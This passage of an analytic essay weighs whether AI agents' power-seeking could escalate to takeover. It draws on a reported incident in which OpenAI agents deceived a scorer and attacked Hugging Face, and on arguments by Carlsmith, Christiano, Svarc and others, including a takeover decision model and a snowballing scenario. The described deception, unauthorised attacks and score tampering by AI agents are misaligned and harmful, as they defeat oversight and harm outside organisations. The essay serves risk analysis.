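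This is reassuring about what the agents wanted in July, but less so about what they might do elsewhere. They tried to deceive the scorer because they thought it was keeping them from passing. If they had expected a person to check their work, they would have had the same reason to deceive that person. The veto on emailing a researcher suggests that some might have been more reluctant to deceive a person, but a single veto is weak evidence.

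### What a reported incident can establish

A well-documented incident proves that a behaviour can happen outside an invented scenario, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it happens. The 700 attackers, for instance, aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model, and they were reading one another's messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 3.5% joined the attack, compared with over 90% of those already established on the message board. The 3.5% figure is a poor guide to what agents would do if they regularly found one another.

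AISI's 10 runs out of 122 give a rate of about 8%, which applies only to the models and the kind of test it used. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. This count can rise because agents behave worse, because people use more of them, or because more people are looking for incidents.

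Companies also choose which incidents to describe. IT-Online reports that OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. This is a sensible way to warn other developers, but it makes the published incidents unrepresentative. If a company had 990 incidents of a familiar kind and 10 of a new kind, and published all the new ones and 1% of the rest, about half of its published incidents would be of the new kind, compared with 1% of all its incidents.

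OpenAI doesn't yet know the full extent of the problem. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that the company has notified more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI is still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expects the review to take months.

Working out an agent's final goal is harder still. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training had produced them. Its own inquiry at OpenAI didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Some readers concluded that the inquiry wasn't truly independent, although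 OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much larger set of transcripts for the last visit.

The investigators also couldn't run the main model themselves. With access to it, they could have repeated the test and told the agents that a correct answer would pass however they got it. If the agents had then submitted their answers without attacking Hugging Face, that would have been strong evidence that they only wanted to pass. If they had attacked anyway, they must have wanted something else as well. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model, and says that even its own researchers can't use it.

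## Would seeking some power lead to seeking power over people?

Seeking some power would not necessarily lead an agent to seek power over people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face sought access and information, and rarely considered people. An agent would have to be very capable to disempower humanity, and would have to expect to gain more from doing so than from any alternative. Estimates of how likely this is vary widely.

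### Six premises and their product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out the argument as six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion.

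| Premise | Probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: people can build such systems at an affordable price | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: they have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking: some systems in use do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
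| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: that loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.4% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5.1%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The total is sensitive to each premise. Someone who considered Possibility certain because of the agents of 2026 would get 7.9%. Someone who was also certain of Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment would get 49%. But someone who kept all of Carlsmith's other numbers and lowered Disempowerment from 40% to 4% would get 0.5%.

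Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems that seek power would necessarily get it. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still do worse than the best organisations, which will have AI of their own. How much its hacking skill helps depends on the defences of its time, and factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars. Early failures could also lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in some countries.

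However, he warns that people may see a problem coming and still not solve it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change is still getting worse. More capable systems may also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict which attempts people would catch.

The way Carlsmith divides up the problem may affect the answer. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that this approach treats safety as the default and catastrophe as something that needs many steps, which may bias people towards low estimates. For example, if someone gives even odds to each of four independent steps, the probability of catastrophe is about 6% if catastrophe requires all four, but about 94% if safety does.

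In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepts that splitting a claim into stages can mislead, but points out that leaving it as one claim can hide how many things have to be true. He also wrote versions of the argument with fewer premises, and versions about things going well. He treats his total as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if a premise were false.

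### When a takeover would be worth attempting

In later work, Carlsmith considered when an agent could rationally try to take over the world. The agent has to be able to make a plan and stick to it. It also has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and serve its goals. The coding agent with the Friday deadline, for example, would gain nothing from a takeover that finished after Friday.

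An agent that meets these conditions compares its best takeover plan with the best thing it could do lawfully. A simple version of the comparison is that it attempts a takeover only if

p × (W − D) + (1 − p) × F > L

Here p is the AI's chance of success, W is how much it values the world it would then control, and D is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain that control, such as lying or killing. F is how much it values a failed attempt, and L is how much it values its best lawful option. In the table, W is always 100.

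| Agent | L | D | F | Chance of success it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content with its lawful option | 80 | 5 | 0 | above 84% |
| Content, and would suffer badly from failure | 80 | 5 | −100 | above 92% |
| Content, with stronger scruples | 80 | 25 | 0 | never attempts it |
| Gets little by lawful means | 10 | 5 | 0 | above 11% |

The classic argument, which Bostrom helped to develop, assumes that a superintelligence could take over easily and in many ways. If it is almost certain to succeed, the consequences of failure hardly matter to its decision. If it has many routes, it can probably find one that its scruples don't rule out. An agent trained never to lie, for example, might mislead people with true statements. Takeover is then the better option for the agent if W is even slightly greater than L.

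If taking over the world were easy, an agent that wants only 32 paperclips could end up doing it just to check that it had them. The plan stops making sense when a takeover is risky. Suppose the agent is already 99.9% sure it has its paperclips. Checking can add at most 0.1 percentage points to that. If a takeover attempt carries a 1% chance that people will shut the agent down and destroy the paperclips, the expected loss is about ten times the most it could gain.

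W also depends on which takeover is available. A person might accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift but not want one they had to bomb flat first. If only a few routes would work, such as hacking data centres and deceiving people, developers have a better chance of training an aversion to all of them. But an aversion that blocks one route may leave another open. In tests, GPT-6 Astra left OpenAI's decoys alone but attacked outside targets in AISI's simulation.

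So the classic argument is strong for a system that could take over at will, but much weaker for one that would run a serious risk of failing if it tried. Those less powerful systems matter too, because people may rely on them to help make later ones safe.

### Wanting some power without wanting all of it

Thorstad, who doubts Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, points out that he very much hopes to be paid every month, but this doesn't make him want to rule the world. In an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argued that instrumental convergence is one reason to doubt that extremely powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone. Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that a father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always better for him, however much he already has.

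Svarc says their conclusion requires a much stronger claim, that for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power would be the AI's best chance of getting what it wants overall, even if doing so destroyed humanity. More capable agents may need more resources, but they may also have more varied goals, including deferring to people or avoiding violence.

Cappelen and colleagues are sympathetic to this, but reply that they were never trying to prove that alignment would fail. They only need to show that instrumental convergence lowers the chance of alignment succeeding by a few percentage points. This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to estimate a risk, though it means giving up any claim that power-seeking AI would destroy humanity by default.

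They also suggest that an AI's desire for self-preservation or power is more likely to end in catastrophe if people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. Such an agent resembles the last one in the table, which would gamble on an 11% chance because it has so little to lose. The risk from this route depends on whether the AI seeks power, whether people treat it very badly, and whether catastrophe then follows. With invented probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it adds 3 percentage points to the total risk of catastrophe.

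One reply to Thorstad is that a small misalignment can matter more as an agent becomes more capable. Take his example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. Suppose it counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1 million units and overvalues each cup by 0.001 units. As an office assistant, it might persuade people to drink an extra thousand cups and gain 1 unit. If it could make all eight billion people drink one more cup, it would gain 8 million units, which outweighs the loss.

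This works only if the value of tea keeps adding up. If the agent cared less and less about each extra cup, so that all the tea in the world was never worth more than 1,000 units, no amount of capability would make the takeover worthwhile. Whether a trained system's goals have such a limit therefore matters at least as much as whether they are slightly wrong. Christiano makes a more practical version of this point in an interview with BetaKit, saying that the incidents so far did very small-scale harm but that similar failures in much more powerful systems might do irreversible harm.

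### Power that people can share

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. By his definition, each has absolute power over the pizza, because each could get any combination of toppings.

It is different when people want different toppings and won't give way. One person can be sure of getting a particular pizza only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney doesn't settle when agents would seek to disempower one another, but the stop switch looks like a clear case of rivalry, because an agent can guarantee that it will keep running only if nobody can stop it. Still, an agent can want to keep people away from one switch until Friday without wanting power over everything else they do.

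Lawful activity could also shift power away from people. Carlsmith notes that an AI system's main route to power might be peaceful, such as selling valuable goods and services. If its best lawful option already made it extremely rich, it would have less reason to attempt a takeover, but people could still end up with little influence. He doesn't assume that humans should always keep power, but he worries about losing it to systems we have lost control of, before we understand what is at stake.

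It is also unclear what kinds of power an AI would want. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) challenges the assumption that advanced systems will represent the world much as people do. If they don't, they might not want familiar kinds of power, or might discover kinds that nobody has thought to guard. This possibility seems less relevant to today's language models, which learn from human writing. The agents in the July attack targeted credentials, computers and information, much as human attackers would.

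### When many agents are strong

Conflict between strong parties is destructive, which gives them a reason to make deals. Suppose two agents are competing for 100 units of resources, and fighting would destroy 30 of them. If each has an even chance of winning everything that remains, each can expect an average of 35 units from fighting. Both would prefer any split that gives each more than 35.

Svarc makes a related point about nation states, which have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict. Nobody would conclude from this alone that states will destroy humanity. To make that case, someone would have to explain how it could happen, perhaps by describing nuclear weapons and the people likely to control them.

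Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between states relies on deterrence, which requires opponents of roughly comparable power. In the example above, suppose one side has a 99% chance of winning and the fight would destroy only 1 unit. Fighting is now worth about 98 units to the stronger side, so it has no reason to accept a deal that leaves the weaker side more than about 2. If humanity were the weaker side, it could lose nearly everything even without a war.

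People might do better if some of the strong agents were on their side. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model in which a superintelligent AI has a 60% chance of being aligned. With only one such AI, people have a 60% chance of surviving. With many, about 60% of them are aligned, and if they all bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones get about 60% of the resources. People then survive for certain, and most would prefer a guaranteed 60% share to a 60% chance of everything.

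The three philosophers qualify this result by noting that the AIs might fight, that the misaligned ones might be able to destroy humanity easily anyway, and that aligned AIs might be less capable and so have a weaker bargaining position. The model also works best if each AI's alignment is largely independent of the others'. If most of them are copies of a few AI systems, a mistake in training could leave hardly any aligned ones to bargain on people's behalf.

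Carlsmith thinks copies might also coordinate and share information much more effectively than groups of people can. The July attack, in which most of the agents were copies of one model, was an early example of copies acting together. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano thinks that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

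Rivalry among AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people, even if no single system became dominant. Carlsmith compares our position to that of chimpanzees, who have very little influence over how the world is run even though no one person or institution rules it.

Tarsney expects the temptation of near-absolute power to matter less in a world with many agents, where no single agent can hope to gain it. A large group of copies with the same goal might hope to gain it together. But agents with different goals would have to divide whatever they won, which makes a joint takeover less attractive to each of them.

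### From one company to the world

Christiano has described how a takeover might grow out of an attack like the one in July. In his account, reported by El Diario de Sonora, AI systems trying to protect their scores could come to see people as the biggest obstacle. They would then prefer people to be distracted, or to rely on systems that had already been hacked. They might take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies until they had displaced humanity.

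thezvi finds this plausible but suspects that many people doubt the snowballing, and lists several ways it could stop. The AI might get its reward and have no interest in controlling anything else. It might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage.

An agent that controls its own scoring already has most of what it wanted, so taking over the world would mainly protect what it has. The calculation resembles the one about checking paperclips. If people are about to switch the agent off and restore the real scores, acting lawfully would gain it almost nothing, and expansion looks attractive. If they are unlikely to notice the tampering, expansion might reveal it. Christiano's scenario is most convincing for an agent that expects people to intervene and has a good chance of stopping them.

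### What the probability estimates rest on

In the first of his Toronto lectures, published with Wiblin, Christiano says that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would make the chance of a takeover "something like a coin flip." By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would make the decisions that humans make today, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. A takeover wouldn't have to kill everyone, but he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

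The coin-flip comparison applies only to the fastest path of development, a condition El Diario de Sonora left out of its report. Christiano hopes the real probability is much lower because he doesn't expect people to take that path, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

According to thezvi, in his November interview he separately put the risk of losing control over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down.

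Christiano says that no quantitative model supports a number like this and that there is no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate, so any figure is a subjective opinion. Carlsmith says much the same about his own estimate, which he calls highly unstable. He suspects that visions of the future as specific as his tend to be wrong. He also says that most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who were already worried about it, and that he can't fully correct for their influence.

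Carlsmith multiplies separate probabilities, which at least lets two people see where they disagree. If they differ only on Disempowerment, they can argue about whether people would manage to contain a system that sought power. Christiano's coin-flip estimate combines all of those judgements in one number, so someone who disagrees with it has to work out which part of his reasoning to dispute.

The estimates also describe different events. Carlsmith's 5% is for an existential catastrophe by 2070 and includes the possibility that nobody builds the relevant systems. Christiano's estimate of about 50% is for a takeover and assumes that developers move as fast as they can. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were a 40% chance of developers moving that fast and a 10% risk if they moved more slowly. The overall risk would then be 26%. The actual chance of developers moving that fast depends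 on what governments and companies decide.
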